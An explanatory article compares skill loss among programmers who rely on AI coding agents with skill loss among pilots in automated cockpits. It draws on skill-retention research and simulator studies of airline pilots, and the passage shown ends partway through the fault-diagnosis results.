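# Skill Loss from AI Coding Tools Compared with Skill Loss from Automation in Aviation and Other Skilled Work

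## What automation takes over from pilots and programmers

Deskilling is a person's loss of the ability to do a task unaided. The usual example is airline pilots. Computers do most of the flying on a modern airliner, but the crew must be able to take the controls at any moment, and pilots who rarely fly by hand may lose some of the skill they need for it. Many people now expect the same to happen to programmers, who have handed a growing share of their work to AI coding tools since the early 2020s. How similar the two cases are depends on what the machine does in each job and what it leaves to the person.

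### The automated cockpit

Flying on instruments takes both hand-eye and cognitive skills. Pilots use hand-eye skills to scan the instruments and move the controls. They use cognitive skills to keep track of the aircraft's position, decide the next step, and work out what has gone wrong when a reading looks odd.

The autopilot takes over the hand-eye work of flying. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Criteria for Operational Approval of Auto Flight Guidance Systems* (1997) defines it as a system that automatically controls pitch (nose up or down), roll (the bank of the wings) and in some cases yaw (nose left or right). To turn by hand onto a heading of 270 degrees, due west, a pilot checks the present heading, banks, watches the turn develop and levels the wings at the right moment, all while holding altitude. With the autopilot on, the pilot turns a knob to 270. The computer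 uses the current heading and bank to calculate which way and how far to turn, and selects a bank angle, usually 30 degrees or less, according to the FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter for pilots. Electrically driven actuators called servos move the control surfaces. The autothrottle sets engine thrust to hold whatever speed or vertical path the crew has selected, so the pilot doesn't have to make constant small adjustments to the thrust levers.

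The flight director is easier to overlook because the pilot still flies by hand while using it. It shows two command bars on the attitude display, and the pilot keeps a small aircraft symbol lined up with them. The computer combines speed, altitude, heading and course into one instruction, which is much of what a pilot otherwise does by scanning the instruments. Pilots therefore use the term "raw-data flying" for flying by the basic instruments, without the autopilot or the flight director. An hour of hand flying with the command bars on exercises less of the skill than an hour of raw-data flying.

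The flight management computer takes over cognitive work from pilots. The crew enters the route before departure as a series of waypoints, and the computer tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next waypoint as each one is reached. A pilot who navigates by radio beacons has to tune and identify each station in turn and select the course to fly from it, which is hard to do without knowing where the aircraft is and what comes next. Large airliners also automate part of the diagnosis of failures, with an alerting system that monitors the engines and instruments, identifies many failures and recommends a remedy.

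In its handbook, the FAA describes the pilot's remaining job as a "managerial role", in which the pilot must watch the system and be ready to fly manually. Under the FAA's guidance for airlines in *Flightpath Management* (2022), each pilot is still responsible for being "fully capable of manually flying the aircraft".

### From line completion to coding agents

Programming depends on cognitive skills, with almost no hand-eye component. These skills are designing programs, reading code, and debugging, which means finding and correcting the causes of faults. Coding tools have taken on this work in stages, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of them.

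Autocomplete, the oldest kind of AI coding tool, is a coding assistant, a tool that suggests or explains code while a person writes. It suggests the next few words or lines as the programmer types, which saves keystrokes and the effort of remembering exact names and syntax. The programmer still decides what the program should do next and reads each suggestion in context. With an interactive coding agent, the programmer describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent edits the files, runs the code and corrects its own errors while the programmer watches and directs it. An autonomous agent takes on a whole task and returns a finished change, usually as a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project), which somebody is supposed to review before it is merged. By then, the agent has designed and written the code and done most of the debugging.

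Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The three economists attribute this gap to bottlenecks later in the process, where much of the work still depends on people.

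More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). The figure counts pull requests and does not measure lines of code. It is also a minimum, since GitHub counts only the agents it can detect.

JetBrains, which makes programming software, asked more than 15,000 professional developers to estimate how they had produced their work code in the previous month (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). On average, they attributed about 47% to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI help, and 27% to themselves with no AI. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. One in five used AI for all of their code. JetBrains'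 *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports from the same survey that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Companies that build the models report higher shares. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024 (TechSpot, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). The head of Anthropic's coding agent said in a post that the figure there was "pretty much 100%" by January 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported for *Fortune*.

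Much of the programmer's remaining work is review, and the amount of review has grown. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision after agents arrived at the 718 firms it studied. Some firms have begun to automate review too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, so the percentages deserve some caution.

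### Bainbridge's argument

Pilots and programmers have thus both moved towards supervising. The best-known account of why this is precarious is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about operators of industrial plants but includes some examples from the flight deck.

The argument begins with a system designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice are monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

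Operators need manual skill to take over from automation, and they need practice to keep it. Bainbridge cites studies of operators who had to move a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its new value, while beginners made it swing back and forth around the target. Fine judgement of how much to adjust, and when, fades with disuse, so a once-expert operator who has spent years watching the automation "may now be an inexperienced one". Such an operator may make the process swing after taking over, and then has trouble telling whether the original fault or clumsy corrections are causing it.

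Diagnostic skill declines for similar reasons. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute for this practice because people forget what they have never had to apply.

People who have only been monitoring an automated process can also struggle to take over at short notice because they lack a current picture of it, even if their skills are intact. Someone in manual control maintains this picture, which is made up of predictions about the process and plans for what to do next. Bainbridge mentions plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. A botched takeover is therefore weak evidence of deskilling on its own, which matters when interpreting accidents such as the loss of Air France 447 in 2009.

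Bainbridge doubted that monitoring could keep the operator in practice. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. And if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual and have a heavier workload. Better automation makes these moments rarer, which gives operators less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, and proposed that operators take control briefly in every shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator.

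The paper reasons from what psychologists then knew about memory and practice, and does not measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. It is best read as a prediction that depends on how fast a given skill fades and how much practice the automation removes. Automation need not remove all practice, since a pilot can switch the autopilot off now and then, and the average developer in the JetBrains survey still writes about a quarter of the code by hand.

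### Losing a skill and never learning it

Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the time, and Bainbridge reports a concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. Never having learned a skill is a different problem from losing it through lack of practice.

Skill decay is the decline of a mastered skill through lack of practice. A captain who navigated by radio beacons for years may struggle to use them again after a decade with a flight management computer. A programmer who used to track down faults by hand may need far longer to find one after two years of passing them to an agent. Failed acquisition means never learning a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. The FAA notes that single-engine training aeroplanes now carry navigation computers and autopilots of a kind once confined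 to expensive aircraft, so a student pilot can rely on them from the early lessons and never learn to hold a mental picture of the aircraft's position. A junior programmer who hands every bug to an agent from their first week at work may never learn to trace one.

A veteran whose skill has faded and a newcomer who never learned it might get the same poor score on a single test. But the veteran would probably improve faster, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

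The same person can risk losing existing skills in one domain and failing to form new ones in another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes using a largely formed skill from forming one, and applies the distinction to a person in a particular domain. An engineer with twenty years' experience who picks up an unfamiliar code library is a learner with that library, which is the situation Anthropic's researchers studied in their coding trial. Seniority is still a rough guide to who faces which risk. Skill decay is a possible concern for senior developers, who have the most skill to lose. JetBrains found that about a quarter of them produce over 80% of their code with agents, a larger fraction than among juniors, who lean more towards AI-assisted writing.

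Economists and sociologists also use "deskilling" to mean that employers redesign a job to need less skill and can then fill it with cheaper workers, a sense associated with Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a version in which people with little training use AI tools to do the same work, and wages fall. This can happen without any individual losing skills.

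"Recovering" a manual skill is ambiguous too. It can mean performing well at takeover, when the automation stops and the person must do the task at once, or relearning the skill to the old standard through renewed practice. A pilot might fly poorly for the first ten minutes after the autopilot disconnects but return to the old standard after two simulator sessions. The airline would spend little on retraining, but the passengers on that flight would still depend on how the pilot flew in those ten minutes. Relearning comes too late in an emergency. According to Bainbridge, a machine has to respond if a failure unfolds within a few seconds, but if it is somewhat slower, operators may be able to gain time with manual responses they have practiced frequently on a realistic simulator. A programmer whose agent is unavailable for a week might manage quite well by relearning alone, provided nothing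 urgent breaks at the start.

### What would show that automation caused a loss

To show that tools have made pilots or programmers worse, a study has to measure their unaided performance (how well they do with the automation switched off) both before and after a period of use. Poor unaided performance after use is not enough, because the people tested may never have been good, or the test may have been hard. Fan writes the two measurements as K₀ and K₁ and the change as ΔK = K₁ − K₀. The later test should include problems that are new to the person and come after a delay, so that it measures what has lasted.

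The change alone is still not enough, because scores drift for other reasons. People get older, change jobs, or find the second test harder than the first. A comparison group that goes through the same period without the tool takes care of this:

effect of the tool = ΔK (with the tool) − ΔK (without the tool)

Suppose programmers who used agents for a year fall from 70 points to 62 on an unaided debugging test, while similar programmers who didn't use them fall from 70 to 67. The agents account for 5 of the 8 points lost, but only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without agents. Random assignment is the surest way to achieve that, because programmers who choose to use agents may already differ from those who don't.

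Measuring failed acquisition depends almost entirely on the comparison group. Beginners start close to zero, so their scores may well rise with the tool, and the loss is how much more they would have risen without it.

Few data sources offer all of this. Usage records from AI companies cover millions of conversations, but Fan points out that they record what people produce with the tool, not what they could do alone. Chen and Stratton's study of 718 firms has a suitable design, because it compares changes over time across firms that adopted AI tools at different dates, but it measures coding activity, software output and employment. If a programmer's output doubled while their unaided skill declined, such data would show only the increase in output.

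## How skills fade and return after months without practice

Bainbridge's prediction depends on how quickly a skill fades once practice stops. Psychologists have measured this directly since the early 1900s by training people, letting them go months without practice and testing them again. These studies also provide most of the evidence on recovery, because the researchers often retrained the participants and recorded how long it took.

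### Hand-eye skills and procedures

In a study published in 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained two groups of people to fly on instruments. One group had five practice trials and the other had ten, and both then went 120 days without practice. Gawron (2019) reports in *The Doing*, a review of research on skill retention, that the participants lost more of their skill at procedures than at tracking, the hand-eye task of keeping the aircraft on its target values. Emergency procedures were among those that faded most. The group with ten trials consistently did better than the group with five, including on the first attempt after the break.

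According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Casner and colleagues, who later tested airline pilots in a simulator, described well-learned hand-eye skills in the 1971 study as "surprisingly resistant to forgetting". The procedures relied on cognitive skills, such as recalling the steps. Ten trials is very little practice compared with an airline career, so the study's results apply better to trainees than to captains.

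Hand-eye skill also seems to survive much longer breaks. Gawron describes a 1962 experiment in which Fleishman and Parker taught people a complex tracking task and retested them after 1 to 24 months. They called retention "extremely great", and performance dropped only after the fourteenth month. In 1973 Wilson had 15 naval aviators make simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than those still flying, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than the one-year group. With about five aviators in each group, Wilson could easily have missed a moderate difference.

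In 1972, Sitterley and Berge tested how well people retained vehicle control and procedural skills in a simulated flight from launch to orbit. Vehicle control held up fairly well for three months, but procedural skills had deteriorated badly after one month and declined sharply again at four months.

How well a task is organised may explain why cognitive skills appear to fade faster than hand-eye skills. Prophet reviewed the research on flying skills in 1976 and found no fundamental difference between control tasks and procedures once he took organisation into account. In a control task, each movement changes the readings, which prompt the next movement, whereas a procedure can be a list of steps that give no clue to what comes next. Some procedures are still remembered well. Johnson taught people to run a conveyor painting process with 83 steps in sequence and 24 numerical settings, and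 found no significant loss after 70 days. If Prophet was right, a programmer who stopped coding would forget an arbitrary command long before forgetting how the parts of a program fit together, although both kinds of knowledge are cognitive.

### How much people lose

Studies use different tasks and scoring, so researchers combine their results by converting each loss into standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around the average. An effect size of −1 means the average score fell by one standard deviation. Someone who was average after training would then rank at about the 16th percentile of the group's scores before the break.

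The best-known meta-analysis of these studies, published by Arthur and colleagues in 1998, combined 189 results from 53 articles. Tatel (2023) gives its main figures in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*. The effect size was −0.01 when less than a day had passed since training, and −1.40 after more than a year, which would move an average performer to about the 8th percentile. People lost much more on tasks scored for accuracy (−1.02) than on tasks scored for speed (−0.33). Losses were similar whether the task came from real work or was invented for the laboratory.

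The figure for breaks of more than a year is often used but uncertain, because it rests on only about four results, or 2% of the total. Half of the results came from breaks of a week or less. A later meta-analysis of work-related training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of −0.38 and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the break. It included no results from breaks longer than 180 days.

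Tatel assembled a much larger set of results. The journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), has 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each month without practice added about 0.08 standard deviations to the loss of accuracy, or nearly one standard deviation over a year. For speed, and for scores that combine speed and accuracy, the figure was 0.06 a month. People had lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, in speed after 13 months, and in combined scores after 11 months.

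These are averages for skills that end in a physical movement, such as typing or surgery. Tatel excluded tasks in which people only recite steps or recognise the right answer. The rates are therefore relevant to flying by hand, but they aren't estimates for debugging or program design, where the movement is trivial.

Nearly all this research has two measurement problems. People who feel rusty may slow down to avoid mistakes, so a timed test can record a loss of speed that is partly extra caution. People also start relearning as soon as the test begins. An average of ten attempts after the break therefore includes some recovery and understates how badly the person did on the first attempt, which is the one that matters when someone has to take over from automation.

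### What slows the loss

Reviewers agree that learning a skill well in the first place is the best protection against losing it, but they disagree about why. In their 1978 review of motor skills, Schendel, Shields and Katz called the level of original learning "the single most important determinant" of retention (quoted in Gawron).

Prophet thought that the amount people forget depends mostly on the length of the break and hardly on how good they were before it. Suppose two pilots score 90 and 70 on a test with a pass mark of 60, and both lose 15 points during a year away. The first still passes with 75, but the second fails with 55. A training manager who looked only at whether they passed would think one pilot had kept the skill and the other had lost it, although both forgot the same amount.

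Other experiments suggest that extra practice also reduces the loss itself. When Youngling and colleagues tested people on simulated space missions, those who had trained for 60 trials lost twice as much skill as those who had trained for 120. But the benefit may not last. Ammons and colleagues gave people either one or eight hours of practice on a tracking task and found no difference between the two groups after two years.

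Occasional practice during the break helps too, mainly for people whose training was short. In experiments by Naylor and colleagues, rehearsing a tracking task improved later performance for people who had trained for five or eight days, but made no difference for those who had trained for ten. All these factors make new learners more prone to skill loss. Gawron cites a study of 200 US soldiers whose scores fell by 18 to 26% on average in the six weeks after basic training. Tatel mentions a group of medical students, only 5% of whom could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

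### How quickly skills come back

Psychologists measure the advantage of relearning over first learning as relearning savings, the share of the original practice that a person doesn't have to repeat:

relearning savings = (original practice − relearning practice) ÷ original practice

Suppose a programmer needed 40 hours of practice to reach a certain standard of unaided debugging. After a year of leaving all debugging to an agent, the programmer needs 10 hours to reach that standard again. The savings are (40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.75, or 75%. They would be 100% if the programmer had lost nothing, and zero if relearning took the full 40 hours.

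Some of the earliest measurements come from psychologists who used themselves as subjects. Tatel reports that Edgar Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. If those 11 days restored his old standard, the savings in practice time were (50 − 11) ÷ 50, or 78%. Hill learned to type over five months and tested how fast the skill returned after 25 years, and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. Single subjects who know what they are testing are weak evidence, but larger studies also found savings. Gardlin and Sitterley reviewed the research in 1972 and found that people typically needed fewer than half the original number of trials to relearn a skill, which means savings above 50%.

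Mengelkoch and colleagues' experiment shows why savings are more informative than raw retraining time. The group with ten original trials needed more retraining trials than the group with five to regain its old level. But that level was higher, and the ten-trial group needed no more retraining than the other group as a proportion of its original training. Raw retraining time alone could wrongly suggest that extra training made the skill harder to recover.

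The most concrete figures for pilots come from *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill* (Seltzer and McBrayer, 1971), which covered 70 private and commercial pilots. Gawron reports that commercial pilots needed 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and an hour and a half in the air to regain proficiency, while private pilots needed 50 minutes and two and a half hours. Calculating the savings in relearning would also require the time each pilot originally took to learn. An operator could fit either programme into a day. The commercial pilots' check-flight performance declined until about five and a half years after receiving their certificates, so even a long decline could be reversed fairly quickly.

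In 1973, the US Army required aviators in other jobs to keep flying a little to stay in practice. A survey of army aviators by Wright that year suggested that the army would get better-qualified aviators for less money if it excused them from flying altogether and gave them refresher training before they returned. This is nearly the opposite of Bainbridge's advice that operators should take control briefly in every shift. Wright's approach works only if somebody knows in advance when the person will need the skill.

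Quick relearning is therefore of little help at the moment a person has to take over from automation. Even in Sitterley and Berge's spaceflight simulation, where participants relearned quickly, they improved after one warm-up run but needed five to become fully proficient.

### Airline pilots after up to two years away

Most of these studies are around fifty years old, and their pilots flew with far less automation than airline crews have now. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study by the aircraft electronics maker Honeywell, partly fills this gap. It tested 24 airline pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 or the Boeing 737, with funding from the FAA. Eight were current under the FAA's rule on recent experience, eight had last flown one of these aircraft 6 to 12 months before, and eight had last flown one 12 to 24 months before.

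Every pilot prepared for and flew the same simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. The trip had seven scenarios: reviewing the flight plan, setting up the cockpit, departure, a request to climb quickly, a holding pattern, descent, and the approach and landing. A pilot working with the researchers served as the monitoring pilot. After each scenario, an interviewer asked the participants what they had looked at and why they had acted as they did. The researchers compared the answers with video recordings and simulator data. No equipment failed, so the study covers routine flying and not emergencies.

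Knowledge of the automation faded most. Pilots who had been away longest often remembered which information they needed, but not which page of the flight management computer held it. Three of the eight pilots in the 12–24 month group took off without switching on the flight director. One noticed within seconds. The other two noticed after 10 to 15 seconds but couldn't find the switch and had to ask the monitoring pilot. A fourth pilot pressed two wrong buttons before finding the one that engages the autopilot. One of the three who had forgotten the flight director couldn't work out what the automation was doing, disconnected it, and flew by hand.

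The pilots remembered how the aircraft performs, the standard flight profile, and the terrain and traffic patterns around the two airports. They all met the altitude restrictions on the descent and landed from stable approaches.

Lubold and colleagues found that pilots were slower or patchier at collecting information, combining it and estimating after a long absence. Planning and prediction varied a great deal between pilots, but not with time away. The researchers had thought that estimating, predicting and planning might be the most vulnerable cognitive skills, because they take conscious effort. They had expected collecting and combining readings to be protected, because experienced pilots do both almost automatically. The most likely explanation for what they found is that a pilot who has forgotten where to find a reading can't collect it quickly, so a gap in memory looks like a decline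 in skill.

Boeing pilots who had been away also took about nine minutes longer on average than current pilots to set up the cockpit and brief the departure, and those away for 12–24 months were significantly slower at both tasks. On the Airbus the times did not differ significantly, but some of the pilots who had been away longest left topics such as terrain, weather or what to do if they had to abandon the takeoff out of their briefings.

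In the fourth scenario, a controller asked the pilots to climb from 28,000 to 32,000 feet in two minutes or less. They had to work out the required climb rate, 2,000 feet a minute, and decide whether the aircraft could do it safely. Pilots who had been away for 12 to 24 months took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act. Several who refused the request had done the arithmetic correctly, but some could no longer recall how far they could safely reduce speed to climb faster. A few seconds' delay is harmless in this situation, and some of it may have been due to caution.

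The pilots made the most errors when programming the holding pattern, and these errors had no clear connection with how long they had been away. A holding pattern is an oval that an aircraft flies while it waits for clearance to continue. The flight management computer filled in the aircraft's arrival course, and the pilots had to replace it with the course on the chart. Twelve of the 24 pilots programmed the pattern wrongly, most often by entering the wrong course. All twelve had looked at the pattern on the display and thought it was right. Three noticed their mistake only when the interviewer asked how they had checked the pattern.

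| Time since last flight | Took off without flight director | Refused the climb request | Programmed the hold wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| 6–12 months | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 12–24 months | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The pilots who had been away longest made as many errors in the hold as the current pilots, which suggests that absence didn't cause the errors. Some pilots may never have learned the task thoroughly, or may have lost the skill while still flying, because crews seldom need to check every detail of a hold. The study has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

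Time away also affected how pilots used the automation. Those who had been away for 6 to 12 months hand-flew the departure for longer than current pilots did, and said they wanted the practice. Those who had been away for 12 to 24 months tended to engage the autopilot earlier because they felt less confident. This evidence is weak because the groups were tiny and the altitudes at which pilots engaged the autopilot varied widely. If the pattern is real, pilots who have been away longer may avoid hand-flying even though they need the practice more.

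Pilots who had struggled to remember things during the first three scenarios found it easier later in the flight, without formal retraining. However, their own impressions were not always reliable. One pilot reported having "the comfort and confidence but not the performance".

### The same pilots five months later

Eleven of the sixteen pilots in the two absent groups came back five months later, having still not returned to airline flying. On average, the Airbus pilots took 5.6 minutes longer to review the flight plan, and the Boeing pilots took 1.2 minutes longer. Several pilots forgot settings they had remembered the first time. Two forgot to arm the system that captures the approach path to the runway, and one had to abandon a landing because the flaps were not in position.

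Performance on the holding pattern improved instead. Six of the eleven pilots had programmed it wrongly in the first session, and four of those six now got it right because they remembered what had happened before. What they had learned by accident in that interview outweighed five more months without flying. This is encouraging for retraining, but it also means that the second session's results reflect learning as well as forgetting.

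One of the reported declines is doubtful. The researchers changed the climb request so that pilots could not repeat their old answer, asking them to climb from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes. Three of the five pilots who accepted reportedly miscalculated the rate of climb. But the researchers themselves calculated it as 1,666 feet a minute, using a difference of 5,000 feet instead of 6,000. The correct rate is 2,000 feet a minute. If they marked the pilots against their own figure, some of the three may have been correct. Better evidence of decline is that four pilots who had accepted the request the first time now refused, explaining that they did not want to do the arithmetic.

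No current pilots took part in the second session, so nobody knows how much a comparison group would have changed over the same five months. The first session had a comparison group, but it was not well matched. The pilots who had been away averaged between 60 and 66 years old, depending on the group, while the current pilots averaged 58 on the Airbus and 48 on the Boeing. Age could account for some of the slowness. The absent pilots also had more flying experience on average, which could have hidden some of the loss. The researchers calculated that they needed 32 pilots to detect the kind of effect they were looking for. The evidence that pilots forgot switches and pages is convincing, because the same trouble appeared in several scenarios and the pilots themselves attributed it to memory, but the evidence from the small differences in timing is much weaker.

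### Pilots returning after the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic grounded thousands of airline pilots at once. In early 2021, the aviation training publisher Halldale brought together airline training managers, researchers, a pilots' association and the European regulator to discuss returning pilots. Halldale's *CAT Leader Forum Skills Decay* records what they had seen.

All the training managers said that experienced crews passed their simulator checks without difficulty after more than six months away, and that their aircraft handling had not suffered. New first officers who had flown only a few months on the line before the shutdown needed several simulator sessions to return to the required level. Both observations fit the research on original learning. The first officers' difficulty is partly a case of failed acquisition, because they had qualified but then missed the months of routine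 flying that would have consolidated their training.

The group also thought other abilities had faded at least as fast as manual flying, and manual flying came back sooner. Pilots found it harder to combine tasks, such as following the radio while talking to the other pilot and watching for the next waypoint. A training captain at Emirates described something like tunnel vision as simulator sessions became more complex. These observations agree with the 1971 experiment and the Honeywell study, but the managers may have known the older research, which could have influenced what they noticed.

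This is expert testimony from managers who had seen many pilots, but they published no scores. Passing a check shows only that a pilot is above the minimum standard, so an experienced captain could lose a fair amount of skill and still pass, like the pilot who fell from 90 to 75 in the example above. Airlines also had a commercial interest in believing that their crews could return quickly. Some major European airlines told the group that their flight data showed no worsening trend after pilots returned. This is potentially stronger evidence, but these airlines had retrained the pilots first.

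Voluntary incident reports linked to lack of practice rose during the pandemic, from one to ten. With so few reports, a handful of pilots deciding to write in could have produced most of the rise, particularly when newspapers were running articles about "rusty" pilots and crews were alert to the problem. Pilots in full practice could also have made some of the same mistakes, because flying conditions had changed. Some airlines had revised their procedures during the shutdown. Controllers with little traffic offered shorter routes that left aircraft too high and too fast on the approach, and half-empty aircraft climbed faster than crews were used to and overshot their assigned altitudes.

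### Absence and daily work with automation

A grounded pilot does none of the job, while a pilot who leaves the autopilot on still programs the flight management computer, talks to controllers, follows the flight's progress and usually makes the takeoff and landing. The second pilot therefore uses the knowledge that faded most in the Honeywell study every day, but may rarely practise scanning the instruments and steering without help, or working out the aircraft's position without the computer. Similarly, a programmer who directs coding agents still reads code and decides what to build, but may go months without tracing a fault by hand.

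If skills fade simply because people don't use them, studies of absence should show the worst case, since people who work with automation every day still get some practice. Tatel describes a second explanation, in which people struggle to retrieve an old skill because they have since learned others that interfere with it. Someone who works with automation learns a new routine for the same situations and might reach for it when the automation stops, while someone on leave may learn nothing that competes with flying by hand. If interference matters, daily work with automation could do harm that studies of absence would miss.

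Returning to unaided work after relying on automation also differs from returning after an absence. Airlines knew which pilots had been away and could give them simulator sessions and easy first flights, as the Halldale group recommended. One airline also lengthened the time between flights so that crews didn't have to hurry. A pilot who has flown with automation all year gets no such preparation before having to take over from it, and may not suspect any loss of skill. Self-assessment is a poor safeguard. When Hollister and colleagues tested private and commercial pilots in 1973, the pilots' ratings of their own skill had no relationship with how well they flew.

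Some older military research studied pilots who still practiced a little. In 1967 Caines and Dainoff compared 176 pilots, some whose duty was flying and some who flew only to maintain their proficiency. According to Gawron, those who flew only to maintain proficiency had more deficiencies in every phase from takeoff to landing, and those who had done so for two years or more had more than those who had started recently. Performance was weakest on tasks that required taking in a lot of information quickly while controlling the aircraft. The military had not assigned pilots to the two groups at random, so the better ones may have stayed in flying jobs. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a few hours of practice now and then will preserve the whole skill.

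## Simulator tests of pilots who fly with automation

Researchers have put working pilots in simulators and switched off parts of the automation to see which skills suffer when pilots routinely fly with it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports the most detailed of these experiments.

The researchers tested 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, 623 of them in the previous year, and had logged about a quarter of their time in aircraft without a flight management computer. All 16 said their early training had included considerable practice at raw-data flying and at navigating by radio beacons. If they did badly at either, it would be more likely that they had lost the skill than that they had never learned it.

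The simulated flights took place around Memphis, an airport most of the pilots had never used. A copilot working with the researchers did whatever the pilot asked but gave no advice and pointed out no mistakes. On a real flight, the copilot would catch some errors, so the error rates apply to a single pilot, not a crew.

### Steering by hand

To test hand-eye skills, Casner and colleagues had each pilot fly at three levels of automation along a route stored in the flight management computer. At the highest level, the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle were on. At the middle level, the pilot steered by hand, following the flight director's command bars, while the autothrottle set the thrust. At the lowest level, the pilot flew by hand on raw data and also controlled the thrust levers. The computer kept track of the route throughout, so this part of the experiment tested steering but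 not navigation.

The pilots flew an arrival, an approach to the runway and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. They used the autopilot only for the arrival. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing distance from the course reached the end of its scale.

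| Error | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival, speed | 4 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 7 of 48 |
| Arrival, altitude | 1 of 48 | 5 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Approach, speed | not flown | 0 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Approach, vertical path | not flown | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Missed approach, speed | not flown | 2 of 32 | 12 of 32 |

Most pilots steered well. On the approach, the few who drifted off the path to the runway noticed quickly and broke off the landing. During the arrival, speed errors were more common with the flight director and autothrottle than when pilots flew on raw data, though the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suspected that some pilots didn't fully understand how the autothrottle behaves when the autopilot is off.

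The one significant difference came in the missed approach, where a lot happens at once. The text of the paper attributes the extra speed errors to flying with the flight director, but its table of counts puts them under raw data. The paper expresses the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of an error are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it didn't:

odds on raw data = 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6

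odds with the flight director = 2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.067

odds ratio = (12 ÷ 20) ÷ (2 ÷ 30) = 9

The error rates were 38% and 6%, a smaller difference than an odds ratio of 9 might lead readers to expect. Each pilot contributed two of the 32 speed assignments, so a few pilots could have made many of the errors.

The pilots' habits may explain part of this result. Eleven of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot off but the flight director on. Only two said they ever practised with everything off. Casner and colleagues concluded that hand flying with the flight director on probably doesn't maintain instrument-scanning skills. They judged the pilots' hand-eye skills to be "largely intact", with some "rustiness".

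### Navigating and finding faults

The same pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They were asked to fly an arrival, an approach and a missed approach using radio beacons. None of the 16 practised this in their normal flying.

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly and fifteen flew to it. They had trouble afterwards, when they had to keep checking the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. Four pilots read out the altitude they were supposed to descend to and then didn't descend. They missed five assigned altitudes by an average of almost 4,700 feet. Four failed to set the course for the final approach, three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing.

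Seven of the 16 pilots (44%) got the missed-approach point wrong, which is where a pilot who can't land must start climbing away. Four of them passed two nautical miles or more to the east of it after failing to set the final approach course. The other three announced it at least three miles too early or too late. The paper's limit for this error is three miles, so one or more of the first four may have been close to acceptable. Even so, only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigational error.

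In the third part of the experiment, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warnings that alert crews to failed instruments and introduced three faults. The pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude, the pilot's heading indicator gave a false direction, and finally a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong. Nearly all the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but far fewer worked out what to do about it.

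Twelve pilots followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, even though a working one was available. They included all five pilots who hadn't checked the other altimeters and seven of the eleven who had, so checking often didn't prevent the error. With the false heading, six pilots turned away from their assigned direction, and only nine correctly diagnosed the fault.

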